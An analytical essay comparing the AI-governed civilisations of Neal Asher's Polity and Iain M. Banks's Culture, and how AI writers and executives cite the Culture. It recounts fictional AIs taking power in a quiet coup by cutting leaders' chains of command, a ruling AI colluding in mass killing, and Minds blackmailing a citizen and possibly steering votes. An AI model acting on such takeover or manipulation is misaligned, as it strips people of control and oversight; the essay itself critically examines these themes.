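# Neal Asher's Polity and Iain M. Banks's Culture as models of AI-run civilisation

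## What are the Polity and the Culture, and how did AIs come to run them?

The Polity and the Culture are fictional civilisations, each spread over many star systems, in which artificial intelligences do most of the governing and most people live long and comfortable lives. The Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks (1954–2013) created the Culture, and the English writer Neal Asher (born 1961) created the Polity. Both settings are space opera, science fiction about starships and wars across the galaxy, and both depend on superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than any human at nearly every mental task. They are also post-scarcity societies, where goods are so plentiful that nobody lacks what they need. Letson (2023), in *Russell Letson Reviews War Bodies by Neal Asher*, recalled that these shared features struck him first when he came to Asher's books two decades earlier.

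Banks published nine Culture novels and a book of shorter pieces between 1987 (*Consider Phlebas*) and 2012 (*The Hydrogen Sonata*). SF Encyclopedia's *Banks, Iain M* notes that life inside the Culture is hard to turn into stories. The novels therefore mostly follow its wars and its meddling in other societies. Banks's 1994 essay *A few notes on The Culture* is the best guide to how the Culture works internally.

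Asher's setting has no such charter. In *An introduction to Neal Asher's Polity Universe books*, Asher says it grew out of short stories in the small presses without much of a plan. His first full-length novel, *Gridlinked*, came out in 2001, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Asher, Neal*. Its hero, Ian Cormac, is an agent of Earth Central Security, the Polity's military, police and intelligence service. Apple Books' *Dark Agent* page dates the latest Polity novel, *Dark Agent*, to 14 May 2026, and Pan Macmillan's *Dark Horizon* page lists the next for April 2027. Asher's own overviews of the series mostly cover plot, so readers have to piece together the Polity's institutions from asides and single scenes.

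### The Polity

Asher tells the early history on his blog, The Skinner. People spread out into the solar system under national governments, governments of single worlds or moons, and large corporations. These "polities" employ AI for gain. A scientist called Iverus Skaidon then links his mind directly to an AI, the Craystein Computer, and in the short time before the link kills him, he invents faster-than-light travel. Groups of colonists leave the solar system, usually frozen for the journey. Shortly after that, the AIs decide they have had enough and take over in what Asher calls a "relatively bloodless coup", known in the books as the Quiet War.

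ISFDB's *Polity Universe*, a page of a science fiction database, dates Skaidon's experiment to 2190 and the Quiet War to sometime between 2050 and 2250. If Asher's order of events also holds, the AIs took power within about sixty years of the invention. The first runcible, a gateway for instantaneous travel between worlds, opens in 2260. The AIs use runcibles to guide a second wave of settlers outward, who quite often encounter the first. By the time the Polity meets the prador, the hostile aliens it fights from 2310, it fills a sphere as wide as the galactic arm is thick, well short of the "galaxy-wide imperium" in the SF Encyclopedia's entry.

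In *Brass Man* (2005), the third Cormac novel, Asher describes how the AIs took over without much of a fight. The passage's opening, which the blog note *Quiet War* (2026) quotes, describes a "slow usurpation" of human political and military power for which even the word "war" is too dramatic. The longer extract in Goodreads' *Brass Man Quotes* describes their method. The AIs set themselves up as corporations, grew very rich and used the money to hire human mercenaries. When national leaders ordered a launch or an attack, the order never arrived or nobody acted on it. Leaders who ordered the destruction of the AIs found that they had no weapons and controlled nothing around them, and that stronger forces and, on the whole, public opinion were against them.

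The public had long held its human leaders in contempt and soon noticed that the AIs were better at running everything. People were also living well under the AIs, and the narrator remarks that it is "very difficult to motivate people to revolution when they are extremely comfortable".

Contempt for politicians might explain why nobody rushed to defend the old governments. Comfort better explains why AI rule lasted, since much of it presumably came from the AIs' good management after they took over. Neither is a complete explanation, because the AIs also had armies and had cut the leaders' lines of command. The narrator's sympathies also matter. The passage reads like one of the extracts from imaginary reference works that open Asher's chapters and that Letson finds "sometimes acerbic", and it presents a history from inside the Polity by someone well disposed to the winners.

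Earth Central, the ruling AI, heads the new order. Other AIs rank below it, first those that run sectors of space and single planets, then those of ships and drones (free-moving robots, some of them built for war). In an extract from *Polity Agent* (2006) in Goodreads' *Polity Agent Quotes*, the narrator names these ranks and says that Earth Central, the sector and planetary AIs and even some ships and drones could raise their own intelligence beyond all known scales within minutes, but don't. The narrator compares them to a human who could learn all of Shakespeare by heart but drinks a bottle of brandy instead.

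The books don't make much of any formal role for humans in this government. Publishers Weekly's review of *Brass Man* says that people have considerable freedom and the AIs make all the important decisions. TV Tropes' *The Polity*, a fan-written wiki page and so a weak authority, describes a democracy in which only a few ruling AIs vote, and only when Earth Central feels like letting them.

The opening chapter of *Brass Man*, reprinted on the novel's AbeBooks page, shows AI rule from a human's point of view. Cormac is aboard a warship whose AI takes no orders from any human captain. The ship has no facility for "AI burn", a means of killing the AI in an emergency, because it was built after the period of extreme paranoia about AIs taking over. By then, they had already taken over. Cormac watches a former mercenary fly away. Polity AIs normally apply the law "harshly and without favour", but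 Earth Central has weighed what this man has done and risked since his crimes and decided to overlook his departure.

The same chapter has a small example of how the Polity grows. An attack badly damages Elysium, an independent community. Its ruler, Dreyden, threatens the Polity ships that come to help, but gives way because Elysium would fall apart without them. A year later, the Polity has absorbed Elysium and Dreyden is "just a businessman" there. As in the Quiet War, but on a smaller scale, capable AIs take over from a human ruler who cannot cope.

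Citizenship in the Polity depends on intelligence. In another of the *Brass Man* extracts on Goodreads, all AIs and some particularly bright pigs qualify, but some humans do not. Nearly everyone carries some augmentation, according to TV Tropes, at least an implant that connects them to the data network. These devices act as buffers, since a direct link between a human mind and an AI still kills the human, as it killed Skaidon. Medicine has more or less abolished ageing. TV Tropes and SelfAwarePatterns' *The Technician* (2025), a reader's review of another Polity novel, both describe a society in which people die only by choice or from something drastic. The review calls AI rule "more or less" benign, but cautions that the qualification is a large one.

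Separatists want to secede from the Polity and its AIs, and some of them turn to terrorism. There seems to be a lawful way out, at least for a whole planet. TV Tropes lists two worlds that resigned and passed to human rule. One became a theocracy, attacked a Polity city with an antimatter weapon and was wiped out in return. The other came back eighty years later as a world of tribal primitives. The wiki's editors think Asher slanted these stories in the Polity's favour, and it is hard to disagree, since the ruin of both worlds makes a case for staying.

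### The Culture

The Polity is a future version of Earth's civilisation, whereas the Culture is a separate federation of seven or eight humanoid species, about nine thousand years old. Banks dated the stories he had written so far from roughly 1300 to 2100 AD. Some thirty trillion people live in the Culture. Its founders lived on ships and space habitats and banded together because they needed one another's support to stay independent of the nation-states and companies they had grown out of.

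Banks thinks that living in space makes such a break likely. Power on a planet, he argues, rests on territory, so a state can surround a rebel enclave and besiege it. A ship or habitat has to be very nearly self-sufficient to survive, which weakens any distant owner's control. The owner can still destroy it, because life-support systems in a vacuum are fragile, but then loses everything the habitat would have produced. Killing rebels also tends to create more of them, and Banks guesses that a government that kills a hundred will have two or three hundred more by the end of the day.

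He concedes that the story could most easily have gone the other way at this point, and he assumes that the controlling power had won before. But he argues that the opportunity is bound to come again, and that the rebels need to win only once. The claim that one win is enough depends on an unstated assumption that a habitat will stay free once it has become free.

People in the habitats, who rely on their neighbours and machines for air, would develop different ideas about property from people on a planet. Banks summarises the result as "socialism within, anarchy without".

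The Culture's planned economy follows from this. Banks believed that a planned economy can be more productive than a market and morally better, though he knew this view was unfashionable. He likened the market to evolution, which tries everything and keeps what works but does not distinguish between leaving matter unused and leaving conscious beings to suffer. Planners can use intelligence to look ahead and pursue a goal. He thought historical planned economies lacked the constant participation of ordinary citizens in choosing the goals and designing the plans.

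The Culture has moved beyond even that kind of planning. Machines do the manufacturing, human work is hardly distinguishable from a hobby, and anyone can experience "anything anywhere for nothing", according to a line from the series that the SF Encyclopedia quotes. The machines are not a slave class, because any job can go to a device well below the level of consciousness. The Culture's AIs regard the computer in charge of a factory as a glorified calculator.

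The Culture had no Quiet War. Its people had AI by about the time they moved into space, and humans and machines worked together, at first simply to survive there. Banks accepts that real AIs might refuse to have anything to do with their makers, then suggests in half a sentence that their software design might be improved on that point. Researchers call this problem alignment, which means making AI systems want and do what is good for people.

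Banks says that other AIs have designed the Culture's AIs for nearly all of its history, within broad limits. These AIs are designed to want to live, to have experiences and to understand things, and to find their own thinking rewarding. Banks does not list concern for humans among these requirements, and seems to have expected it to come with intelligence and good company. He does not describe the Culture's founding, except to say that it was more troubled than the Culture's later manner would suggest.

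The most powerful of these AIs are the Minds, which run the ships and many of the habitats. A Mind controls its ship as a brain controls a body. The ship needs no crew, and Banks describes the humans aboard as "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites". But most citizens live on Orbitals, which are rings about three million kilometres across that spin to produce gravity and day and night. Nearly every Orbital has a Hub at its centre, which houses the controlling AI, often a Mind. This AI runs or helps to run transport, manufacturing and maintenance, and answers questions.

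The Culture's citizens formally make decisions by vote. Anyone may propose a ballot on any issue at any time, and every citizen has one vote. On local questions, anyone the outcome would affect may vote, human or machine. A Hub or other supervising machine usually carries out and monitors the decision, while humans, often taking turns, serve as liaison officers with little executive power. One of the few rules the Culture keeps strictly is that the more someone wants power, the less access to it they should have. Ships have less to vote about, but Banks writes that even the most arrogant "at least pretend to listen" when their guests ask for a detour to see a supernova.

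The SF Encyclopedia says that the Minds govern the Culture. Banks's essay supports a milder reading for the Orbitals, where votes settle things, but he describes no way for the voters to compel a Hub that declined to act. The few AIs that turn out to have personality problems can choose between co-operative redesign, a more limited role and a kind of exile. Presumably other AIs enforce this. The Polity's AIs rule openly and by rank, whereas the Culture's Minds hold no office above the citizens but carry out everything the citizens decide.

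The Culture relies on manners instead of laws. Someone who is rude stops getting invited to parties, while a murderer is offered treatment and given a slap-drone, a machine that follows them for life to make sure they never kill again.

Leaving the Culture is easier than leaving the Polity, and Banks describes it in more detail. A person may move to another civilisation but loses access to Culture technology, and Contact, the branch that deals with other societies, checks that the newcomer doesn't start with too great an advantage. A few such misfits end up working for Special Circumstances, Contact's covert service, which does things the Culture would otherwise think wrong. Whole populations can also leave. When ships and habitats voted on war with the Idirans, a minority declared itself neutral, and many of its people never came back.

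The table sets the two societies side by side. On money, the evidence for the Polity comes down to Dreyden and his business.

| | The Polity | The Culture, as described by Banks |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | AIs take over from human governments and companies, as Asher recounts on The Skinner | Ships and habitats break away from states and companies and form a federation |
| Who holds power | Earth Central and the AIs below it; Publishers Weekly has AIs making all the important decisions | Citizens vote, Hubs and other machines carry out the results, and Minds run the ships |
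| Law and punishment | AIs normally apply the law harshly, in the chapter on AbeBooks, though Earth Central can let an offender go | Manners in place of laws; treatment and a slap-drone for murderers |
| Money | Private business survives in at least one absorbed community, in the same chapter on AbeBooks | Material scarcity is unknown, and the only real value is sentimental |
| Human enhancement | Implants are nearly universal, according to TV Tropes; immortality is open to those who want it, according to SelfAwarePatterns | Inherited genetic changes, glands that release drugs on command, change of sex at will; most people live three and a half to four centuries, and some choose immortality |
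| Whether one can leave | Two planets resigned and both came to grief, according to TV Tropes | People and whole factions can leave; an individual who renounces the Culture loses its technology, and Contact supervises the move |

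## How far can the AIs be trusted, and is the Polity really darker?

With its coup, its terrorists and its harsh law, the Polity looks like the darker of the two societies. How the AIs behave is a better test of that than the mood of the books. The evidence includes the endings of *Line War*, *Excession* and *Look to Windward*, so this section contains spoilers.

### Rogue AIs

Many of the AIs that turn on people in Asher's novels are left over from the prador war. During the war, orders that no soldier should have to obey drove one of them, Penny Royal, insane, and its mind broke up into a swarm. Afterwards it roams the Polity and the Graveyard, the devastated border zone between the Polity and the prador kingdom, selling people transformations into their own ideal. The results are grotesque, and the buyers always suffer for the bargain.

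Asher makes Penny Royal more than a monster. In *The Technician*, Amistad, an old war drone interested in insane minds, finds it, removes the part that made it mad and keeps it as an assistant. In the later Transformation trilogy, which begins with *Dark Intelligence* (2015), Penny Royal may be atoning for what it did or following some larger plan. A forensic AI called the Brockle hunts it, and Asher describes the Brockle as dangerous too.

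The war also left behind drones and warships that had no role in peacetime, and some of them came to despise humans. They become a serious threat when they get hold of Jain technology, an ancient alien relic that gives its users great power while taking control of them. Erebus, the enemy in *Line War* (2008), is one such Polity AI. According to a reader's review on LibraryThing's *Line War* page, it left the Polity with many volunteers and some unwilling AIs, then merged them all with itself and the alien technology. The Polity had built ships in enormous factories when it was losing the war, and it seems to have given little thought to what armed, intelligent machines would do after the war ended.

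The Culture takes more care with its weapons. A drone built for Special Circumstances that turns out to be psychologically unsuited to the work must choose between having its personality altered and giving up its weapons. Minds with quiet temperaments look after the warships in storage.

The Culture's best-known deviant is the *Grey Area*, a ship in *Excession* (1996) that reads minds. Any Mind could work out what someone is thinking by examining the cells of their living brain, but Minds consider this so wrong that, if the Culture had written laws, the first would protect the privacy of thought. The *Grey Area* is the only Mind known to do it, and the others shun it.

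*Look to Windward* (2000) offers only limited evidence that the taboo holds even when lives are at stake. Major Quilan, a soldier of the Chelgrian people, travels to an Orbital to destroy its Hub Mind. He carries the means inside his head, and his superiors have blanked parts of his memory in case the Mind looks there. The Mind never does, but it has little need to. It already knows about the plot because the dead admiral whose personality Quilan also carries is a spy for the Culture.

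Even so, a person who meets a rogue AI in the Polity may end up maimed or dead, while the Culture ship *Grey Area* is an outcast for violating privacy.

### Wrongdoing by the AIs in charge

Earth Central's actions in *Line War* are a stronger reason to distrust the Polity than those of the outlaws Penny Royal and Erebus, because Earth Central is the government.

Erebus begins by killing millions of people on Klurhammon, a farming world of no military importance. More attacks follow, with no obvious pattern. The Polity's defence is oddly passive. One LibraryThing reader noticed that the AIs only react to Erebus, and Markus (2013), in a review of *Line War*, wrote that Earth Central Security's preparations strike some observers as too little, too late. Meanwhile, according to Pan Macmillan's synopsis, Cormac starts to question the motives of his AI masters.

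He is right to. The fullest account of the ending on LibraryThing comes from a reader called Bookstooge, who had read the novel twice. The scattered attacks were feints to clear a path to Earth. Cormac concludes from the clues that the AI at the head of the Polity had colluded with Erebus since Erebus first found the Jain technology. The AI justified this by saying that humanity was stagnating. Millions of people, possibly billions, had died. Cormac kills the AI, and one of its subminds takes over, knowing that he may come back if it ever goes as far.

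"Colluded" could mean that Earth Central helped Erebus, encouraged it or merely let it proceed, and the feeble defence is consistent with all three. In each case, the ruler of the Polity let huge numbers of its own citizens die to improve the species. Bookstooge also calls the AI "ECS", the name of its security service, but his description of it as the "Head Honcho AI" shows that he means Earth Central.

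The way Earth Central is removed and replaced is nearly as troubling as its crime. Cormac removes it himself, without any court or assembly, using an ability that no human should have, and its successor is a piece of the old ruler. Fear of Cormac keeps the new ruler honest, and another reader on the same page approves of his role as a bogeyman. That protection lasts only as long as Cormac survives and stays cleverer than the AI he is watching.

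The conspirators in *Excession* target outsiders called the Affront, an expanding species that is systematically cruel to subject peoples and to its own females and young males. A few Minds from an informal group with loose ties to Special Circumstances decide to stop the Affront by any means. They manipulate the Affront into seizing a store of mothballed Culture warships, to give the Culture an excuse for war. The war that follows is brief.

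Banks likened some of these Minds to "barbarian kings presented with the promise of gold in the hills". The same novel shows how much damage one of them could do. The *Sleeper Service*, an eccentric ship that has nominally left the Culture, means well but misjudges the situation and launches a fleet of 80,000 warships under its own remote control.

The Chelgrian civil war was a worse failure, and this time the plan was Contact's. *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks*, a critical essay in The New Atlantis, retells the history behind *Look to Windward*. Contact's Minds, secretly observing the Chelgrians, decided that their rigid caste system was blocking their development and covertly created a movement for equality. The civil war that followed killed billions. The Culture then admitted what it had done, whereas Earth Central had not admitted its own actions before Cormac caught it. But the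 admission could not undo the deaths, and Quilan agrees to his suicide mission because his wife was among the dead.

Part of that mission closely resembles Earth Central's crime. Somebody with very advanced technology helped the Chelgrians to attack the Orbital, and the Hub Mind suspects a group of warlike Minds who wanted to stop the Culture from growing complacent. If it is right, some of the Culture's AIs were willing to endanger an Orbital full of people for much the same reason Earth Central gave. Banks never confirms the suspicion, whereas Asher shows Earth Central being caught and killed.

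The Culture takes revenge on the Chelgrians by sending an artificial assassin, which kills one of the conspirators in an exceptionally gruesome way and stays for a while to look at the body. An essay in The New Atlantis points out that nobody else is there to be frightened, so the cruelty has no obvious purpose as a deterrent. The essay raises the possibility that something in Special Circumstances has gone wrong.

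Special Circumstances agents half admit this. In *Use of Weapons* (1990), the agent Diziet Sma tells a recruit that her service works in "the moral equivalent of black holes", where the usual rules of right and wrong no longer apply. He replies that this could be a good excuse for bad behaviour, and she agrees that it might be.

On intervention abroad, the Polity's stated rule is stricter than the Culture's practice. The Culture's Contact section gave the Chelgrians no vote on its plans for them. In *The Line of Polity* (2003), a brutal theocracy rules the planet Masada from orbit, and many people on the surface want the Polity to take over. The Polity will do so only if at least eighty per cent of the surface population votes for it. The vote eventually reaches that figure, although an outbreak of Jain technology gives the Polity other reasons to come.

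### Dissent and crime

Much of Earth Central Security's work involves Separatists. At the start of *Gridlinked*, Cormac is investigating some of them on the planet Cheyne III, and he leaves the case only because a disaster elsewhere has killed thirty thousand people. Readers on Goodreads compare him to James Bond, and he has something like Bond's licence to kill. As a young soldier keeping order on worlds the prador had bombed, he discovers in himself what Asher calls "a cold capacity for violence".

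Secession seems fairly ordinary. A passage from *The Line of Polity*, quoted by a Goodreads reviewer, describes a shifting border where worlds were "subsumed by or seceded from the Polity", which makes the fan wiki's story of two planets that resigned more believable. Secession doesn't help a Separatist whose neighbours are happy under the AIs, and who can presumably either emigrate or put up with it.

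The Polity can also be lenient. After the fall of Masada's theocracy it grants a general amnesty, which makes some former rebels so angry that they keep hunting the old officials themselves. It treats one of those officials, Jeremiah Tombs, less well, putting its curiosity ahead of his recovery, though nobody means him harm. An alien creature called the Technician has mutilated him and driven him mad. The Polity looks after him but withholds full treatment when it finds that the creature has altered his brain and put something into it. About twenty years after the rebellion he is only beginning to recover, and Amistad pushes him along to find out what he is carrying.

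The standard case in the Culture is the murderer who is given a slap-drone. Banks says there are milder versions for people who are merely violent. Few people need a slap-drone. Gurgeh, the hero of *The Player of Games* (1988), tells a foreigner that there is little crime because few motives for it remain and because everybody carries a terminal, a device linked to the local Mind, which makes it hard to get away with anything.

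This is gentle compared with any real prison. But while Banks describes the treatment only as an "offer", the murderer cannot refuse the drone. Giving someone a lifelong guard that nobody can bribe or outrun is a use of force, even if the guard never has to act.

Gurgeh's case shows that the Minds will coerce the innocent too. Special Circumstances wants him to help bring down a cruel empire by playing the game on which its politics depend. He is blackmailed into going, apparently by Special Circumstances' own Minds. The New Atlantis maintains that no Mind in the series harms a person. That is true only if harm excludes blackmail and people from other civilisations aren't counted as persons.

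The Culture is at its most tolerant when whole groups want to leave, and nothing in the Polity compares with this. By Banks's reckoning, the Peace faction, which refused to fight the Idirans, still consists of millions of ships, hundreds of Orbitals and entire star systems. Many of its members prefer to stay outside the Culture as long as the majority will not renounce force. The Zetetic Elench also broke away.

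### The two wars

The prador attacked the Polity at first contact. The Polity had relied on runcibles for travel and had too few warships, so it fought a long retreat in which whole solar systems were wrecked, suns exploded and billions died. One human pirate captured millions of people and used prador technology to turn them into mindless slaves. The AIs saved the Polity. The prador abhor AI and have none, and they could not match the output of the Polity's war factories. Eventually a prador captain saw that his side could not win, overthrew his king and made a truce.

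Letson calls the Prador war a war of survival, and finds that *War Bodies*, set in the conflict's last years, deals directly with the strain such a war puts on the Polity's ideals. Penny Royal is one result of that strain.

The Culture's war with the Idirans, a religious empire, was far bigger. According to the appendix to *Consider Phlebas*, as reported by the fan encyclopedia The Culture Wiki, the war began in 1327 and lasted forty-eight years and a month. It killed 851.4 billion sentient beings, give or take 0.3 per cent, including slaves, civilians and conscious machines, an average of nearly fifty million a day. It also destroyed more than ninety-one million starships, 14,334 Orbitals and fifty-three planets and major moons. SuperSummary's study guide to the novel gives the same death toll, along with the appendix's description of the conflict as "a small, short war" by galactic standards.

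Asher's "billions" is too vague for an exact comparison. If it means ten billion, the Idiran war killed about eighty-five times as many people. Without a figure for the Polity's population, we can't tell which war killed a larger share of its people.

The Culture also had more choice than the Polity, because it voted to fight while the prador forced the Polity into war. According to the Culture Wiki, some academics think the Culture could easily have avoided the war and fought on moral grounds, because Idiran expansion would have stopped it from helping less advanced societies. The Idirans share the blame, since they set out to kill as many civilians as they could in the early years, hoping to make the Culture sue for peace. The New Atlantis blames the Culture for destroying the fifty-three planets, but the appendix's figures are totals for the whole war.

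The Culture is the darker society if "darker" means more deaths, or more deaths in an avoidable war. Anyone who calls the Polity darker must mean something else by the word.

One difference is that Asher more often describes violence up close. A Goodreads reader proposes a drinking game for the Cormac novels, with a drink whenever Asher introduces a character and kills them horribly in the same chapter. Banks gives his figure of 851 billion casualties in an appendix. *Consider Phlebas* also has scenes of cannibalism and torture, but few of his readers will remember the Culture mainly for that.

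AIs also turn on their own people more often in the Polity. Erebus and Earth Central between them kill enormous numbers of Polity citizens. The victims of the Culture's Minds are mostly foreigners, such as the Chelgrians, and its own citizens seldom suffer worse than Gurgeh does. The choice of plots exaggerates this contrast. Banks sets most of his outside the Culture, while Asher's hero is a security agent who goes wherever the Polity is in trouble, so neither series can show how its AIs ordinarily behave.

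Two AIs damaged by war show the same contrast on a smaller scale. After the prador war, Penny Royal mutilates strangers. The Hub Mind in *Look to Windward* was a warship in the Idiran war, and its memories still torment it centuries later. It arranges for a successor to look after its Orbital, then kills itself and Quilan, who also wishes to die.

The last difference is that the Polity openly uses force at home, through armed agents and an acknowledged ruler, whereas the Culture relies on slap-drones and manners.

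### Is the Culture's control only gentler?

The Minds' control over people is arguably as complete as Earth Central's, only more pleasant. The New Atlantis emphasises Marain, the language that Minds invented to shape the way its speakers think. When Gurgeh spends a long time speaking a foreign language instead, a drone notices his personality changing. The essay adds that the Culture's drugs and entertainments dull resentment before it becomes a habit, and concludes that the power of the Minds is largely "the power of control". The Minds are very good at managing people who speak Marain and use the Culture's drugs, but much worse at predicting anyone else, which would explain how they blundered into the Chelgrian war.

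Some of this evidence also supports the opposite view. People choose when to release the drugs from their own glands. They can also tell a Mind to stop listening, and it apparently does. In his doctoral thesis, *The Culture of 'The Culture'*, Norman rejects the view of the Culture as an empire. He accepts that a structure like the Culture's could serve bad ends as well as good ones, but argues that the Culture constantly examines itself to prevent this. However, the Minds, whose trustworthiness is in question, would have to do much of the examining.

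Voting raises the same problem. Horza, the shape-changing mercenary in *Consider Phlebas*, doubts that most citizens really favoured fighting, "no matter how they had voted", in a line SuperSummary quotes. He is not neutral, since he works for the Idirans and hates the Culture's machines. But an Orbital's Hub is also its library and main source of information, so a Mind that wanted a particular result could influence voters through what it told them, without tampering with the count.

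The Peace faction is the best reply to Horza, since so many people would hardly have left after losing a sham vote. But they left aboard ships and habitats, and a Culture starship is its Mind, so Minds left with them. The split shows that Minds can disagree and that humans may follow either side, but not what happens to humans whom all the Minds oppose.

Banks's closest case is a megalomaniac who gets hold of a starship with no AI in it and sets out to make himself a god on some backward planet. Banks writes that the man is free to fly there, and that Contact is equally free to follow him and do whatever it thinks appropriate to stop him harming anyone. Most people would want Contact to stop him, but they would still be relying on Contact to decide what counts as harm.

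## How have people concerned with real AI used the two?

People who write about the future of AI often cite the Culture but hardly ever the Polity. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent writer on the dangers of superintelligence, wrote in *Amputation of Destiny* (2008) that if you bring up science-fictional utopias with a halfway sophisticated audience, someone will mention the Culture. Writers on LessWrong, a forum about AI and rationality, were still linking to his post in November 2025. In *What Is It Like to Be a Superintelligent Machine?* (2026), the science writer Horgan returned to the old question in his title while reading *Excession*. Mark Zuckerberg chose *The Player of Games* for his public reading list, and Jeff Bezos calls Banks "a huge personal favourite", according to Boucher and McAvan in *The Digital Tech Broligarchy’s Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction* (2026).

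The Polity has nothing comparable. A web search finds no posts about it on LessWrong or the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, many of whom worry about AI.

Part of the reason may be that Banks explained how his society works and said he would like to live there. A commenter in the Hacker News thread on *The Culture Novels as a Dystopia* (2025) quotes a CNN interview in which he called it "my secular heaven". Asher has written no comparable guide, and Earth Central's crime makes the Polity unappealing as a goal.

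### Yudkowsky's case against the Minds

Yudkowsky wrote his post for a series on "fun theory", his name for the question of what would make life worth living once technology had removed most hardships. He wanted to persuade people who reject a radically improved future because they can't imagine being happy in it.

He thinks the people of the Culture have several problems. Their games are complicated but have no lasting consequences. When they want something, they ask a Mind, which helps them get it instead of telling them to work it out themselves. They don't get any cleverer with age, and he suspects this is connected to their choosing to die after about four hundred years.

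Yudkowsky's main complaint is about the Minds, and he explains it with C. S. Lewis's Narnia. Four children fight the White Witch alongside Aslan, a talking lion who musters the army and defeats the witch, and who could have done both without them. The children are "just along for the ride", and he thinks the humans of the Culture are too.

Yudkowsky starts from a passage in *Consider Phlebas* about the one desire the Culture cannot satisfy from within, the urge not to feel useless. The Culture therefore does good works among less advanced societies, and these are the "sole justification" for its people's comfortable lives. He finds this position unstable. A good life in the Culture would need no outside justification, and rescuing other people can't fix a bad one, because one day there will be nobody left to rescue. The Minds could also do the good works better and faster. Humans need to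 be needed, but the Minds don't need them, so the Minds become the main characters in humanity's story.

Yudkowsky uses a thought experiment to answer the objection that the real fault is the Minds' meddling, which laws could stop. He asks whether you wouldn't prefer a Culture that kept its technology, wealth, health and freedom, and also let people grow, but had no Minds. He says anyone who objects that the rest is impossible without the Minds has admitted that they are a drawback to be accepted in exchange for it. That is fair, but some drawbacks are worth accepting, and the thought experiment cannot settle whether this one is.

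Yudkowsky's remedy is for the people alive now to become more intelligent at a pace that is good for them, and then to decide what kind of galaxy to make and who should live in it. He thinks the first superintelligence should, if possible, have no feelings or experiences, making it a powerful tool rather than a new person. Creating a new kind of sentient mind is a huge, irreversible step, and he does not want to take it on his own authority. If superintelligent persons do exist, he thinks they should stay out of the affairs of human-level people, or else those people should have different emotions, so that they don't mind being overshadowed by the Minds.

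One commenter on the post replied that humans do need the Minds. He blamed the fall of past civilisations mainly on people who sought military glory, and thought that only something like the Minds could protect everyone else from such "usurpers and barbarians". This is a good argument for a guardian stronger than any would-be tyrant, but the guardian needn't be a person. Yudkowsky's unfeeling superintelligence might protect people just as well, and would presumably be less likely to conspire, as some Minds do in *Excession*.

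The same commenter argued that the Minds would gain from trading with humans even if they were better at making everything, because of what economists call comparative advantage, where each side makes what it is relatively best at. Another commenter replied with an example in which one unit of resources supports either a Mind, which can make 1,000 widgets or 2,000 gadgets, or a human, who can make one widget or one gadget. Two Minds can produce 1,000 widgets and 2,000 gadgets between them, but a Mind and a human can produce only 501 widgets and 1,000 gadgets. Trade doesn't protect humans if the resources that keep them alive could support another Mind instead.

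Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, takes a similar view of the real economy. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he expects comparative advantage to keep people useful for a while, perhaps even for a short time after very powerful AI arrives, but not once AI is cheap and good at nearly everything.

A commenter pointed out a problem with Yudkowsky's remedy, which is that out of six billion people, at least one will want to become a Mind immediately and could then make everyone else's efforts superfluous. Yudkowsky suggested fencing off people who grow too fast, or slowing down their experience of time so that others can keep up. Another commenter replied that people care how fast they live, so this would split society into groups that could hardly talk to each other, and some people would still be the most capable. This reply seems the most damaging, since being overshadowed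 by a former neighbour may be no better than being overshadowed by a Mind.

Other readers didn't mind. One wrote that he would never be the main character anyway, so he saw no reason to care. Another recalled a scene in *Look to Windward* in which a composer, Ziller, asks a Mind whether it could write symphonies as beautiful as his. It could, but it denies that this diminishes his achievement, and the conversation turns to people who climb mountains they could reach by helicopter.

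Amodei agrees with them. He writes that most people are not the best in the world at anything, and that it doesn't seem to bother them much. He enjoys video games and swimming, and thinks that meaning comes mostly from human relationships. This is a good answer to the worry about feeling useless but a weaker one to the worry about destiny, because someone can be happy climbing mountains and still have no say in what happens to the world.

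When a commenter complained that Yudkowsky was only listing his own intuitions, Yudkowsky replied that he didn't know what else an argument about ultimate values could consist of.

Nobody seems to have applied his argument to the Polity, so this answer is inferred from the novels. The Polity probably does better than the Culture at letting people grow. Implants let its people partly merge with machines. Humans also matter more to the plot than the children do in Narnia, since Cormac finds out what Earth Central has done and kills it. But humans keep this role only because the AIs refrain from making themselves vastly cleverer.

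The Polity's history looks worse than the Culture's. Humans and machines built the Culture together, whereas the Polity's AIs took over a civilisation that humans were already running, which is very close to what Yudkowsky means by amputating someone's destiny. Earth Central even shares a version of his worry, since it complained that humanity was stagnating.

### What AI leaders have said about the Culture

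Boucher and McAvan quote Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, calling the Culture series "formative" and "the best picture of a post-AGI future". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most mental work. In 2020 Hassabis said the series represents how the universe would look once humanity has built AI and lives alongside it. These short remarks don't show whether he would want Minds to run things or just likes the abundance and the starships.

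Near the end of his essay, Amodei retells *The Player of Games*, in which Gurgeh beats the emperor at the empire's own game. The game is so complex that people's strategies tend to reflect their political outlook. Amodei therefore takes the victory to show that the Culture's values can win even in a contest designed by a society that believes in ruthless competition.

Amodei thinks the Culture's values win in reality too, because they are "the sum of a million small decisions that have clear moral force". For example, people easily agree that children shouldn't die of a disease we can prevent, and then that everyone's children deserve the same protection. He thinks enough steps like this lead to the rule of law, democracy and Enlightenment values, and that AI could help humanity get there sooner. Boucher and McAvan misreport him as thinking that the Culture's values win because the Culture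 uses AI to short-circuit competition and violence.

Amodei's retelling leaves out the Minds, who apparently blackmailed Gurgeh into playing. Because these superintelligences arranged his victory, it is weak evidence of what fairness and co-operation can achieve without them.

Amodei doesn't propose the Culture's system of government either. The Culture has no written laws, while he hopes for the rule of law and says he is not suggesting that AI should literally replace judges. He comes closest to the Culture when he wonders how people will live once their work has no economic value. One possibility he raises is that AI systems might run a capitalist economy and give people resources for whatever the AIs think it makes sense to reward. He says that this and the other possibilities he raises all have plenty of possible problems.

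Elon Musk described himself in 2018 as a "utopian anarchist of the kind best described by Iain Banks", and his family office is called Excession, according to Boucher and McAvan. He also warned that year that AI could become "an immortal dictator from which we can never escape", a remark Yadin quotes in *Quiet War*. The Culture depends on AIs that are more or less immortal and that nobody could overthrow. Musk may think that the Minds are benevolent and that real AIs might not be, but he doesn't explain in either remark how he reconciles the two views.

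Literary Hub's *Elon Musk Just Doesn’t Understand the Sci-Fi Visions of Iain M. Banks* also finds Musk's fondness for the books paradoxical, but because of how Banks writes about wealth. Banks often treats his villains with empathy, but not Veppers, a rapist, torturer and enslaver who illustrates how money and power corrupt.

### Critics of the Culture as a model

Boucher and McAvan, literary scholars at Deakin University in Australia, think the technology leaders have misread Banks. They see the novels as ironic and balanced between utopia and dystopia, so a reader who misses the irony takes them as a blueprint.

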